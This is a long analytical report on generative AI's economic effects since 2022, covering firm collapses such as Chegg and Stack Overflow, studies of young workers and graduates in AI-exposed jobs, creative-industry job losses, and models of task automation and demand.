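Clients are also asking for different work. Posts that involve AI offer fixed budgets about 52 percent higher than other posts in the same category and month. Hourly rates are only 1.5 percent higher, but freelancers hired by the hour work 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days, so clients are buying bigger projects at roughly the same hourly rate. Chin and colleagues work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both have an interest in showing that AI and freelancers can prosper together, but the collapse they found in content writing runs against that interest.

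Yiu, Seamans and colleagues found that freelancers in fields exposed to AI shifted towards other kinds of work and bid for more valuable contracts, though this was harder for specialists. Many freelancers also use AI to work faster, but clients can increasingly do the same work without them.

### Services that did not shrink

Duolingo, a language-learning app, competes directly with Chegg's language lessons. Its revenue doubled after ChatGPT's release, from about $370 million in 2022 to about $748 million in 2024, although it had looked vulnerable to chatbots that can hold a conversation in French for free. Chegg's skilling revenue, part of which comes from language lessons, fell 4 percent in 2024.

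Learners probably pay Duolingo more for a routine that gets them to practise every day than for information about French. They also open the app directly instead of arriving through a search, so Google's summaries can't easily divert them.

Reddit, a collection of discussion forums, is a closer match for Stack Overflow because people go there with questions that a chatbot could answer. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compares forums where people ask for information with other forums on the site. Posts in the information-seeking forums rose 5.1 percent relative to the others, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error rules out a relative fall larger than 3.4 percent, well short of Stack Overflow's 25 percent.

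This result covers the period around ChatGPT's launch, and the larger changes in those forums came later. Gao and Hahn found an 8.3 percent fall in Reddit's advice communities, but even that is a third of Stack Overflow's early loss. Reddit may have lost less because people want to hear from others who have had the same problem, or because they find it a friendlier place to ask. If the second explanation is right, Stack Overflow's years of closing newcomers' questions left it with users ready to leave as soon as they had an alternative.

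### The measured dates and the transferred ones

For the three recent cases in the table, the start date is ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

| Case | Peak and lag | First year below half | Years from start date to halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chegg, revenue | 2021; minus 1 year | 2025 | 3 |
| Stack Overflow, questions | 2016; minus 6 years | 2023 | 1 |
| Upwork, content-writing posts | Unknown | Probably 2025 or earlier | About 2 |
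| Britannica, sales (from Encarta, 1993) | 1990; minus 3 years | 1996 | 3 |
| Recorded music, revenue (from Napster, 1999) | 1999; none | 2010 | 11 |
| Newspapers, advertising revenue (from 1995) | 2005; 10 years | 2013 | 18 |

Applying the older industries' timelines directly to Chegg would have misjudged the timing of its decline by at least eight years. Recorded music gives the smallest error. Its revenue peaked in the year Napster launched, so seven of the eight years arise because its revenue took longer to halve than Chegg's. Newspapers give an error of fifteen years, eleven of which come from the lag between the arrival of online rivals and the peak in revenue. Newspaper advertising revenue kept growing for a decade after those rivals appeared, whereas Chegg's revenue was already falling when ChatGPT arrived.

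Britannica's timeline, by contrast, would have given late 2025 if counted from Encarta's launch, which is almost exactly right. Both companies also sold answers to students and their families, and both lost to a product that its owner could afford to give away. Microsoft paid for Encarta out of its Windows profits. Google pays for its summaries with search advertising, and OpenAI supports free users with subscriptions and investors' money.

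The match between Britannica and Chegg doesn't show that Britannica is the right model for AI in general, since Britannica is one company and Chegg is in the table because it collapsed. A forecaster who applied the same three years to Duolingo would have predicted that its revenue would halve by 2025, but it had doubled by 2024. The match does suggest comparing a firm with other firms rather than with a whole industry. An industry's total revenue falls more slowly than revenue at its worst-hit company, because customers often move to a competitor and some parts of the industry are hardly affected. Newspapers, for example, kept their circulation revenue while classified advertising collapsed.

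And only four years after the start date, every case that has already halved is bound to be a fast one.

### What the fast cases share

These services all deliver their product over the internet, but they differ in how customers find them and how easily customers can leave.

| Case | Free or cheap AI substitute | Can customers leave at once? | Depends on search? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chegg | Yes | Yes, at the end of a month | Heavily | Revenue halved in four years |
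| Stack Overflow | Yes | Yes | Heavily | Questions down 92% in three years |
| Freelance content writing | Yes | Yes, after each job | No | Posts probably halved |
| Publishers | For some pages | Yes | Heavily | Page views down 10–15% in one large network |
| Duolingo | Partly | Yes | Little | Revenue doubled in two years |
| Reddit | Partly | Yes | Partly | No measurable fall at ChatGPT's launch |
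| Business software | Partly | Rarely | Little | Revenue still growing |

A fast collapse seems to require that customers can leave at once, but this is not enough, since Duolingo's and Reddit's users could have left just as easily. Dependence on search made things worse for Chegg and for publishers, but content writing fell without it. The collapses differ most clearly from the other cases in whether the AI's output does the whole job for the customer. For example, a student who only wants the answer to a homework question needs nothing else once a chatbot has given it. This explanation relies partly on hindsight, because in 2022 one could easily have argued that Chegg's students were paying for reliable, expert-checked answers and would not trust a chatbot.

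Only a small part of the economy combines these features. At its peak, Chegg's annual revenue was less than a sixtieth of what American newspapers earned from advertising in 2005, and content writing made up about one in twenty posts on a single freelance marketplace. Chopra and colleagues put computing and technology at 2.2 percent of American wages, but salaried staff do much of that work on long projects, and an employer can't drop them as easily as a student cancels a subscription.

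Some work in larger sectors, even one as different from Chegg's as law, is exposed to chatbots in much the way Chegg was. A small business that once paid a lawyer to draft a simple contract can try a chatbot first, for free and without telling anyone. A law firm would see such losses in the number of small jobs it receives well before they made much difference to its revenue.

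## Employment in knowledge and creative work since 2022

Most people who do knowledge or creative work are employees, and employers can't drop them as quickly as clients can drop freelancers. Researchers have looked for AI's effect on these jobs in household surveys, payroll records, unemployment claims and graduates' earnings. Their results seem to conflict, partly because the studies measure different things.

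### The mix of occupations

The Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University, has made the most direct comparison between AI and earlier technologies. Its researchers measure how quickly the mix of American occupations has changed since ChatGPT's release, and compare that with the periods when personal computers and then the internet spread. They use a dissimilarity index, which they calculate from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. The standard formula is:

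D = ½ × Σ |occupation's share of workers now − its share at the start|

Suppose an economy has only clerks, nurses and cooks, who make up 40, 30 and 30 percent of workers. A few years later the shares are 35, 34 and 31 percent. The changes of 5, 4 and 1 percentage points add up to 10, and half of that is 5, so 5 percent of workers would have to switch occupation to restore the original mix. The total is halved because it counts each move twice, once in the occupation that shrank and once in the one that grew.

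The Yale team published its first results in October 2025, covering the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the earlier periods, but the team called this "not a large difference" and wrote that it "predates the widespread introduction of AI", as quoted in Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*. According to Stan Ventures, the mix shifted by about 7 percentage points in the first six years of the internet period, from 1996 to 2002, and the AI period was running about one point higher than the earlier ones. Nolan (2025) reported for Fortune that most of the recent shifts were already under way in 2021.

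The team also sorted jobs by exposure to AI. The shares of workers in high-, medium- and low-exposure jobs had hardly changed, and unemployed people were no more likely than before to come from exposed jobs. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the October 14, 2026 update again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, and that shifts in the mix of occupations still did not clearly follow AI's arrival.

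This is good evidence against an economy-wide upheaval but little evidence about whether a single industry is collapsing. Newspaper publishing, video rental, photofinishing and travel agencies, whose collapses forecasters now use as models for AI, together lost roughly 560,000 jobs from their peaks, about 0.4 percent of the 132 million jobs on American payrolls in 2000. Even if all those jobs had been in occupations that existed nowhere else, losing them would have raised the index by less than half a point over more than twenty years, too little to reveal the collapses.

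The timing also makes the comparison less reassuring. A 33-month period from the start of 1996 ends in autumn 1998, before revenue had begun to fall in any of those industries. The index calculated then would have shown little sign of the disruption the internet later caused them.

Changes within an occupation don't affect the index. A programmer who once wrote code and now mostly checks what an AI system has written is still counted as a programmer. Friedman, who writes about AI on Substack, argues that AI has changed the work itself in ways that such tools can't measure. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, the Yale team concedes that its method might also miss disruption limited to small groups of workers, but says it would detect widespread disruption.

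### Workers aged 22 to 25

The best-known evidence of a small loss of jobs to AI comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. It ranks occupations by exposure to AI and divides them into five groups.

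Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (89 jobs instead of 110 for every 100 in 2022). News reports that give only the 19 percent figure make the fall sound larger than it was, since nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the other three groups.

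Older workers had no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent. Across all ages, employment grew by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 6 percent in the sample as a whole.

These figures are compatible with Yale's because people aged 22 to 25 in the more exposed occupations made up less than 6 percent of the ADP sample. An 11 percent fall in their number would change a dissimilarity index by about 0.6 points at most, and if employers replaced them with older people in the same occupations, the index would not change.

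The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and the drop in departures was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested whether the kind of AI use mattered, using Anthropic's classification of conversations with Claude. Use counts as automation when people hand Claude a task, and as complementary when Claude helps them do it. Where automation was one standard deviation higher, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew by about 10 percentage points less. The difference was about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and smaller still among older workers. Where complementary use was higher, employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster.

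This pattern is the best reason to think AI is involved. Higher interest rates could have slowed hiring overall, but there is no obvious reason why they would most hurt young people in the jobs that Claude's users automate. The gap was also nearly the same when the economists left out computer occupations, so it doesn't only reflect a slump in hiring programmers.

Education is the most serious difficulty in measuring AI's effect. Occupations more exposed to AI employ more graduates, and in the main version of the analysis, controlling for the share of graduates cuts the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 points to 9. In a larger sample of firms, the gap falls from 19 points to 6 and is no longer statistically significant. If something else has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the lower figures are closer to the truth. But AI is good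 at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so controlling for education may also remove part of AI's effect.

Exposed jobs did unusually well early in the pandemic, rising about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones by mid-2020, but they lost that advantage by November 2022. They have since fallen about 17 points below their pre-pandemic position. The end of a pandemic boom can explain the decline before November 2022, but it doesn't clearly explain why the decline continued for more than three years after that. Still, research described by Nemecek, based on more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles, found that the classes of 2021 and 2022 were already entering exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, which suggests that something else was hurting young graduates before they had to compete with ChatGPT.

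Iscenko and Millet (2026) show how an ordinary hiring slowdown could look as if it targeted beginners. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and its employers neither hire nor dismiss anyone for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. The other age groups stay the same size because workers from the next younger group replace those who age out.

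Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where people tend to start at similar ages whether or not the job is exposed. That makes it less likely that the gap comes only from graduates starting work later, but hiring may still have slowed more in exposed occupations for some reason other than AI.

ADP's clients are also not typical of American employers. The sample has few very small firms, so it would miss young people who found work at start-ups. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP data but 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and the 2-point gap could be due to chance. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources nearly agree, at 23 and 21 points. Most of the disagreement comes from education,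 health and public administration, where the survey shows young people in exposed jobs doing better than others. The ADP result therefore seems fairly reliable for office-based business services, but it probably overstates the gap among young workers across the economy.

### Looking for work

Slower hiring can raise unemployment without any extra layoffs. If 1 percent of workers lose their jobs each month and 25 percent of unemployed people find one, unemployment will settle at about 3.8 percent. If the share finding a job each month falls to 20 percent, unemployment will rise to about 4.8 percent.

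*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), an analysis from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, finds that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022, especially among young workers. People in the exposed occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not leaving their jobs any faster.

Economists at the Dallas Fed had concluded in January 2026 that employment of young people in exposed jobs fell mainly because fewer were moving straight into work from outside the workforce, not because unemployed people were struggling to find jobs. This is a slightly different conclusion, but both could be right, since a student who accepts a job before graduating never counts as unemployed. A weak market could mean fewer such students and a longer search for people who have already lost a job.

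It is harder to tell how much of the slowdown is due to AI. In *Aggregate or Structural?*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) grouped unemployed people by how steadily they usually work and how exposed their occupation is to AI, then measured the share who left unemployment each month. Between July 2023 and March 2026, that share fell most for people with steady work histories in exposed occupations. But this group is a small part of the unemployed and accounted for at most a third of the overall fall. People from less exposed occupations accounted for about half.

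Borovičková and Macaluso conclude that AI is an important cause but not the main one. Even a third may be too much to attribute to AI, because their exposure scores come from a 2020 paper that predates ChatGPT, and anything else that hurt the same office jobs would produce the same split. People who stop looking for work also count as leaving unemployment, so the rate only approximates how many find jobs.

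Layoffs may have risen among some exposed workers in California. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) matched the state's unemployment insurance claims to the AI exposure of claimants' occupations and found no statewide surge in AI-related claims through May 2026. But claims had risen since ChatGPT's release, and stayed high, among college-educated workers in exposed occupations and among exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area. The technology industry is concentrated in the Bay Area, so the rise there may reflect the industry's own cycle of hiring and cuts as well as AI. In the September update, the three-month average of claims from highly exposed occupations fell by 4 or 9 percent, depending on the measure of exposure.

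### New graduates

Studies that sort unemployed people by their last job leave out graduates who have never had one. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) includes them by measuring the AI exposure of college majors. A major's exposure is the average exposure of the jobs that its recent graduates typically entered before the technology spread. An accounting degree counts as exposed because accountants' tasks are, even if this year's graduates work in restaurants.

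*Graduating into Disruption*, which the Census Bureau published in September 2026, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent among graduates of the majors most exposed to AI. Earnings fell partly because graduates took jobs in lower-paying sectors.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the Current Population Survey to test whether unemployment had risen among people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compared the summer of 2026 with the same months in the previous four years. They also compared these graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. None of these comparisons showed a significant rise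 in unemployment.

The official unemployment rate leaves out people who want a job but haven't recently looked for one. Including them raises the graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points, but Fairlie and Wu still found no significant increase in this broader rate in 2026. This is evidence against the idea that the official rate misses a sudden rise because graduates have stopped looking for work.

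A gradual rise would be harder to detect by comparing 2026 with earlier summers, because most of those summers came after ChatGPT's release and the ADP gap was already widening during them. If AI had been making graduates' job searches a little harder every year, the baseline would already include some of the effect. Fairlie and Wu chose 2026 because they thought it might be the first year in which firms used AI widely enough to affect graduates, and their results are mainly evidence against a jump that summer.

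The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* also finds little sign of special harm to graduates. The four occupation groups that have grown most since 2023 employ 85 percent of young graduates. But these groups are very broad. "Professional and related" jobs, which grew 3.1 percent, include both nurses and programmers. The growth figures also cover workers of all ages, so a group could keep growing even if a firm employing people in it stopped hiring graduates altogether.

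### Pay

AI might reduce pay even if employers don't cut staff. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using Anthropic's data to identify those where people use AI most. It reports a 6.7 percent "decline in real wage growth" in these occupations after 2023, but no effect on employment.

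That phrase could mean that wages ended up 6.7 percent lower than they would otherwise have been, or that a 2 percent annual rise shrank to 1.87 percent. The first reading fits their estimate that 5.8 million workers lose $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each. The second would cost a typical worker closer to $100 a year.

The loss was largest among service workers, at 24.3 percent, and was 10.7 percent in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations. High earners showed no significant effect. This is a strange result if AI is the cause, because chatbots seem better suited to the work of well-paid analysts than to most service jobs. Pay in low-wage jobs moved unusually after the pandemic, which may explain part of the measured loss.

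Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs, both among people who stayed with the same employer and among young people starting a new job. Their data exclude bonuses, overtime, tips and shares, so cuts to any of these would not affect the result. The data also come mainly from larger firms, while Edlich and Slok compare averages for whole occupations. Present evidence for a fall in young people's employment is stronger than the evidence for a fall in wages.

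### How the results can fit together

The differences in who and what the studies measure are large enough to explain most of the conflict.

| Source | What it measures | Result | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Budget Lab | Mix of occupations, all workers | No clear link with AI | Small groups; changes within a job |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Full-time jobs at ADP's client firms | Ages 22–25 in exposed jobs 19% behind their peers | Jobs at new and very small firms |
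| Kaymak | Unemployment by occupation | A larger rise in exposed occupations | People who have never had a job |
| *Graduating into Disruption* | Graduates' first jobs and earnings, by major | Employment down 5 points, earnings down 13%, in the most exposed majors | People without degrees |
| Fairlie and Wu | Unemployment of all recent graduates | No significant rise in summer 2026 | Worse jobs; harm already present in 2023–25 |
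| Edlich and Slok | Average pay and employment by occupation | Pay down 6.7%, employment unchanged | Differences between young and old |

Suppose 200 students graduate from highly exposed majors. In a normal year, 180 of them find work, 120 in exposed occupations. When employers cut back, only 170 find work, 96 in exposed occupations. A payroll study would show a 20 percent fall in exposed jobs, while a study of majors would show a fall in employment of 5 percentage points, from 90 to 85 percent.

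Only ten more of the 1,000 graduates are out of work, because 14 of the 24 who missed out on an exposed job found a different one. If half of those ten are actively looking, unemployment across the class rises by about half a point. A household survey with few recent graduates could easily fail to distinguish that increase from chance variation. The 14 who took other jobs may be earning much less, but they still count as employed.

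The Yale and Cleveland analyses come closest to contradicting each other. Yale's finds no link between AI and unemployment, while Kaymak's Cleveland analysis finds that unemployment rose more in exposed occupations. Their different measures of AI may explain the different results. The Cleveland analysis ranks occupations by what AI can do, whereas Yale's latest update uses measures of actual use. In 2025 the Yale team found little correlation between exposure and the work people did with Claude, so the two approaches can put quite different jobs in the top group.

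Payroll records, the Cleveland analysis and the Census Bureau's data on graduates all show young people in exposed fields doing worse than other young people. That much seems well established, but the size of the gap and how much of it AI explains remain disputed. A review published by Brookings calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature, which is fair as a judgement about the cause.

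### Film, publishing and the other arts

Job losses in creative industries are much easier to see. Politano counts more than 200,000 over four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. American media industries have otherwise lost jobs this heavily only in the recessions of 2001 and 2008, and there is no recession now. Film and television lost more than 100,000 jobs, nearly a third of their total, and written publishing lost more than 70,000.

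AI probably did not cause most of the job losses in film. If the total fell by about 50,000 in the last year, roughly 150,000 of the jobs had already gone by September 2025. OpenAI launched Sora 2, its second video generator, only around then, and earlier systems could rarely produce a scene that a studio would use. Studios may have used AI sooner for scripts, storyboards or effects, but those tasks employ far fewer people than a film set does.

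The end of the streaming boom fits the dates better. Streaming companies had ordered huge numbers of new programmes to compete for subscribers, then ordered fewer when they began trying to make a profit. Strikes by writers and actors then stopped much of American production for about half of 2023. The strikes can't explain why employment was still near a 30-year low in the summer of 2026, but a lasting cut in the number of programmes could. Politano also notes that traditional films and television are losing viewing time to videos by social media users, some of whom now make them with AI. AI could therefore be reducing employment in Hollywood even if no studio uses it.

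Offshoring could have much the same effect on American film crews as a cut in orders. Comparing the number of new productions with the number of American jobs helps to tell them apart. If studios still make as many programmes but employ fewer Americans, work has probably moved abroad or each production needs fewer people. If the number of productions has also fallen, the end of the boom is the better explanation. Neither offshoring nor the end of the boom explains job losses in graphic design. Live broadcasting is harder to move abroad than film production.

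Publishing was shrinking long before generative AI. In the years before 2016, American newspapers were losing 10 to 12 percent of their jobs every two years, or about a fifth every four years. At that rate, an industry would lose 70,000 jobs in four years only if it started with more than 300,000. If written publishing employed fewer people than that in 2022, its decline has accelerated, and the loss of search traffic to Google's AI summaries might be one reason. Otherwise, the older trend is enough to explain the whole loss.

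In-person entertainment grew over the same four years, which is evidence against a general fall in arts spending but weaker evidence of AI's effect than it first appears. Theatres and concert venues had closed during the pandemic and were probably still rehiring in 2022, so they would have grown over the next few years anyway.

Film and publishing account for roughly 85 percent of the creative jobs lost, and the losses in both have good explanations other than AI. The other 30,000 or so were in fields such as broadcasting, streaming and graphic design, where Politano describes the recent losses as an unusual break from calmer years. Graphic design is the most convincing case for displacement by AI. Image generators became available to the public in 2022, clients can use the results without a film crew or a distributor, and freelance artists lost work after these tools appeared. Even if AI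 caused all 30,000 losses, it would explain only about 15 percent of the total.

### The pace compared with earlier collapses

By 2000, four years after its start date, the internet had eliminated few jobs in the industries it later shrank. Travel agencies had about 3 percent fewer jobs than at their 1997 peak, photofinishing employment had peaked in 1999, and newspaper advertising was still growing. Employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI has grown 4 percent since ChatGPT's release, but this does not rule out a later collapse in some of them.

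Film and television employment is falling much faster. It fell by nearly a third in four years and, if it continued at the same rate, would halve in about seven, around 2029. Photofinishing jobs took seven years to halve, video rental jobs ten and newsroom jobs thirteen. But AI probably didn't cause most of the decline in film, so this rate doesn't measure how fast AI displaces workers.

The fall among young workers in exposed occupations is a better candidate, but it is slow. Their employment fell 11 percent in three years and seven months, and at that rate it would take about 21 years to halve. The decline shows no sign of speeding up so far. The gap with their less exposed peers reached 15 percent in the first 32 months and widened by about 4 points in the next 11, a slightly slower monthly pace.

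Young workers in AI-exposed jobs resemble the young telephone operators of the 1930s more closely than they resemble workers in any internet-era industry. The number of young operators fell by 61 percent while the number of other operators grew. At the present rate, the number of young people in AI-exposed jobs would fall by about 28 percent in a decade. But telephone companies could switch a whole city to machines at once, and no employer has yet found a way to replace all its junior analysts at once.

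## What AI replaces, compared with what the internet replaced

The dial telephone did the work of switchboard operators. The technologies that shrank record shops and video rental chains mostly changed how customers got songs and films, which people still made. Generative AI can make the song, picture or article itself, so in this respect it is more like the dial telephone than Napster. The halving times of businesses that distributed songs and films may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly AI will replace illustrators or copywriters.

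### Delivery and production, case by case

| Industry | What digital technology replaced | What people went on providing |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded music | Discs and the shops that sold them | Songs |
| Video rental | Shops | Films |
| Newspapers | Printed advertisements | News |
| Photographic film | Film, and most developing and printing | Photographs |
| Travel agencies | Booking, and some of the advice | Flights and hotel rooms |

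Music and video rental fit the distinction best. A song copied through Napster was the same recording as the one on the disc, so it was a close substitute from the start, and mainly slow connections limited its spread. Anyone online can generate a song with AI, but listeners may not want it in place of one by a musician they like. Music's timeline measures how long a nearly perfect copy took to reach people, so it doesn't show how long an imperfect AI product will take to become good enough, which a forecast for AI has to estimate.

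Sectors disrupted by AI may not recover the way the music industry did. Record companies regained their revenue by licensing the same songs to Spotify. An illustrator whose client now generates the pictures with AI has no finished work to license, unless courts or legislators make AI companies pay for their training data.

Newspapers are a less clear case, because Craigslist did no reporting and yet thousands of reporters lost their jobs. Those losses came later, when publishers cut their budgets because they had lost advertising revenue. A publisher that uses AI to write articles can lay off reporters while its revenue is steady, so jobs could fall before revenue does, or without any loss of revenue.

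Photofinishing is a partial exception. Its staff made something, the prints, and digital cameras removed most of the need for that work.

Travel agents are the clearest exception because they sold advice along with tickets, such as which connection was risky or which hotel suited a family. Websites let travellers work out much of this for themselves, yet about half the jobs survived. Travel agents may be a better precedent than music for accountants or lawyers who give routine advice, although AI can answer follow-up questions and no travel website in 2000 could.

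AI can also be a delivery technology. When Google uses AI to summarise a health website's page, people still wrote the page, but the website loses the visit, much as a record shop lost a sale. Publishers therefore face both kinds of competition.

### How much more buyers have to want

Whether cheaper production reduces employment depends partly on how much more people buy. Suppose 100 illustrators each finish ten pictures a month, and AI doubles that to twenty. If clients now want 1,500 pictures a month instead of 1,000, 75 illustrators can supply them. If clients want 2,000, all 100 keep their jobs, and if they want 2,500, there is work for 125. In this example, employment falls if the number of pictures sold grows by less than 100 percent and rises if it grows by more.

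The growth needed depends on how much of the work AI takes over. If AI does a share s of the work behind each picture and people still have to do the rest, output per worker rises to 1/(1 − s) times its old level:

| Share of working time AI takes over | Output per worker | Growth in sales needed to keep every job |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times | 33% |
| 50% | 2 times | 100% |
| 75% | 4 times | 300% |
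| 90% | 10 times | 900% |

These figures exclude the time people spend checking the AI's work, but they still show why moderate automation can leave employment unchanged while extensive automation rarely does. A small business might commission its first logo if the price fell by 90%, but it is unlikely to want ten logos.

Economists measure how buyers respond to price by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in quantity bought for each 1 percent fall in price. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the usual rule that employment rises if this elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

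That rule assumes that prices fall as fast as the labour behind each unit. If wages are 60 percent of the cost of a picture and the other costs stay the same, doubling output per worker reduces the cost by only 30 percent. Sales then have to double in response to a 30 percent price cut, which takes an elasticity of about 1.9. If the firm keeps part of the saving as profit, the elasticity has to be higher.

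Forecasters mostly have to guess how much demand for a service changes with its price. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, points out that supermarket scanners record how shoppers respond to the price of tinned tomatoes, but economists have no comparable data for legal services, graphic design or software engineering.

### When the remaining tasks gain value

The table treats the tasks that AI can't do as a fixed chore. They may instead become the most valuable part of the job. Imas describes a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which a job's output is the quality of all its tasks multiplied together, so one botched task spoils the whole. A worker divides her hours equally among the tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time she spends on it. If AI takes over k of her n tasks and does each at quality θ, then:

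output = θ^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k)

Here h is her total hours and a is the quality she achieves per hour. Suppose a job has four tasks and ah is 4, so that each task, and therefore the output, starts at 1. AI takes over one task and does it only half as well as she did, but she now has a third more time for each of the other three. Output rises by about 19 percent, to 0.5 × (4/3)³ ≈ 1.19.

In real work, quality seldom rises in proportion to the time spent. A lawyer who spends a third longer with each client doesn't necessarily give advice that is a third better. But the direction of the result is plausible, and Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, reach a compatible result with a different model. They estimate that moderate exposure to AI benefits workers on average, though the effect on each person's pay depends on how good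 they are at the tasks that remain.

The protection could end suddenly. Imas argues that firms have the strongest incentive to automate a job's last task. If a firm spends $10 million to automate one task out of twenty, it still has to pay the worker, but the same investment in the only remaining task saves the whole wage. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers, whose job is mostly one task, than about management consultants, even though consultants score higher on exposure. A commenter on the essay inferred that some professionals would become steadily more valuable until they suddenly weren't needed. If so, rising pay would mislead forecasters.

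Evidence from firms supports the milder part of this account. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) found that firms wanted fewer workers in occupations whose tasks were, on average, more exposed to AI. The reduction was smaller where exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, because workers could put their effort into the others. The overall effect on employment was modest because firms that adopted AI became more productive, which increased their need for labour.

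### How firmly the tasks hold together

Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, argue that exposure to AI is an incomplete guide because employers pay for jobs, which are bundles of tasks. If an employer can cheaply separate the exposed task from the rest, the bundle is weak. AI then does the task, the job narrows, and employment or earnings can fall if buyers don't want much more of the product. In a strong bundle, AI helps with the task but a person still does the job. According to a Princeton summary of this work, tasks can be hard to separate because actions must be synchronised, because knowledge carries over between tasks, or because the employer can measure only their joint results.

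Radiology is the standard example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products and that radiologists are in short supply. Besides reading images, radiologists check findings against a patient's history, judge urgency and sign the report. But an ageing population accounts for part of the shortage, so the shortage doesn't prove that this bundle of tasks alone protected their jobs.

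Bundled tasks can also become easier to separate. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps in which AI can carry out several in a row and a person checks only the final output. Small gains in reliability can then have large effects. In a five-step chain, a system that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the chain 59 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it does so 95 percent of the time.

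*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* finds that AI can both broaden and narrow jobs. Checking AI's work usually takes less skill and time than doing the work, so one person can cover more steps. But if AI makes it easier to hand work over, firms can divide it among narrower specialists. Theory alone doesn't establish which effect is larger.

Upwork's job posts give some evidence of broader projects. Chin and colleagues found that posts involving AI more often combine tasks that clients rarely requested together before generative AI. They also cite earlier research in which OpenAI matched some work-related ChatGPT messages to a particular occupation's activities. In 43.5 percent of the matched messages, people were attempting a task that traditionally belongs to an occupation other than their own. For example, a shop owner who drafts her own advertisement removes that task from a copywriter's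 job without any employer reorganising work.

A strong bundle of tasks may protect only the senior person in it. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) describes how a firm can keep its top job intact while eliminating the less expert job that included the automated task. That would fit the payroll evidence that employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen among young people and grown among older workers.

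### A substitute that improves

Most forecasts by analogy treat the new product as finished on its start date. Narayanan and Pace (2025), in *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons' Paradox in AI Labor Markets?*, build a model in which it gets better every year. Buyers choose between a human-made and an AI-made version of the same thing. The important number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily buyers switch between the two when their relative price changes. AI's share of spending is:

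r = 1 / (1 + ((1 − α)/α) × p^(σ − 1))

p is the AI version's price as a fraction of the human version's, and α is the weight buyers give to the AI version. When σ is below 1, price cuts reduce AI's share of spending, because buyers pay less per unit and buy only a little more. When σ is above 1, AI's share approaches 100 percent as its price keeps falling.

The model rests on these assumptions:

- Effective computing power grows exponentially at a constant rate, g.
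- σ starts at zero and rises in proportion to the logarithm of computing power. If δ is the strength of that link, σ after t years is δgt.
- The AI version's price falls exponentially at a constant rate, d.
- The price of the human version never changes.

It follows that σ reaches 1 after 1/(δg) years, however fast the price falls. In their illustrations, Narayanan and Pace set α at 0.001 and start AI at half the human price. Solving their equation with those values, for several of their combinations of growth rates, gives these times:

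| δg | d | Years until σ reaches 1 | Years until AI has 10% of spending | Takeover time (10% to 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.5 | 40 | 48 | 5.6 years |
| 0.075 | 0.5 | 13.3 | 19.4 | 3.8 years |
| 0.075 | 1.5 | 13.3 | 15.9 | 1.9 years |
| 0.225 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 8.6 | 2.4 years |
| 0.225 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 1.3 years |

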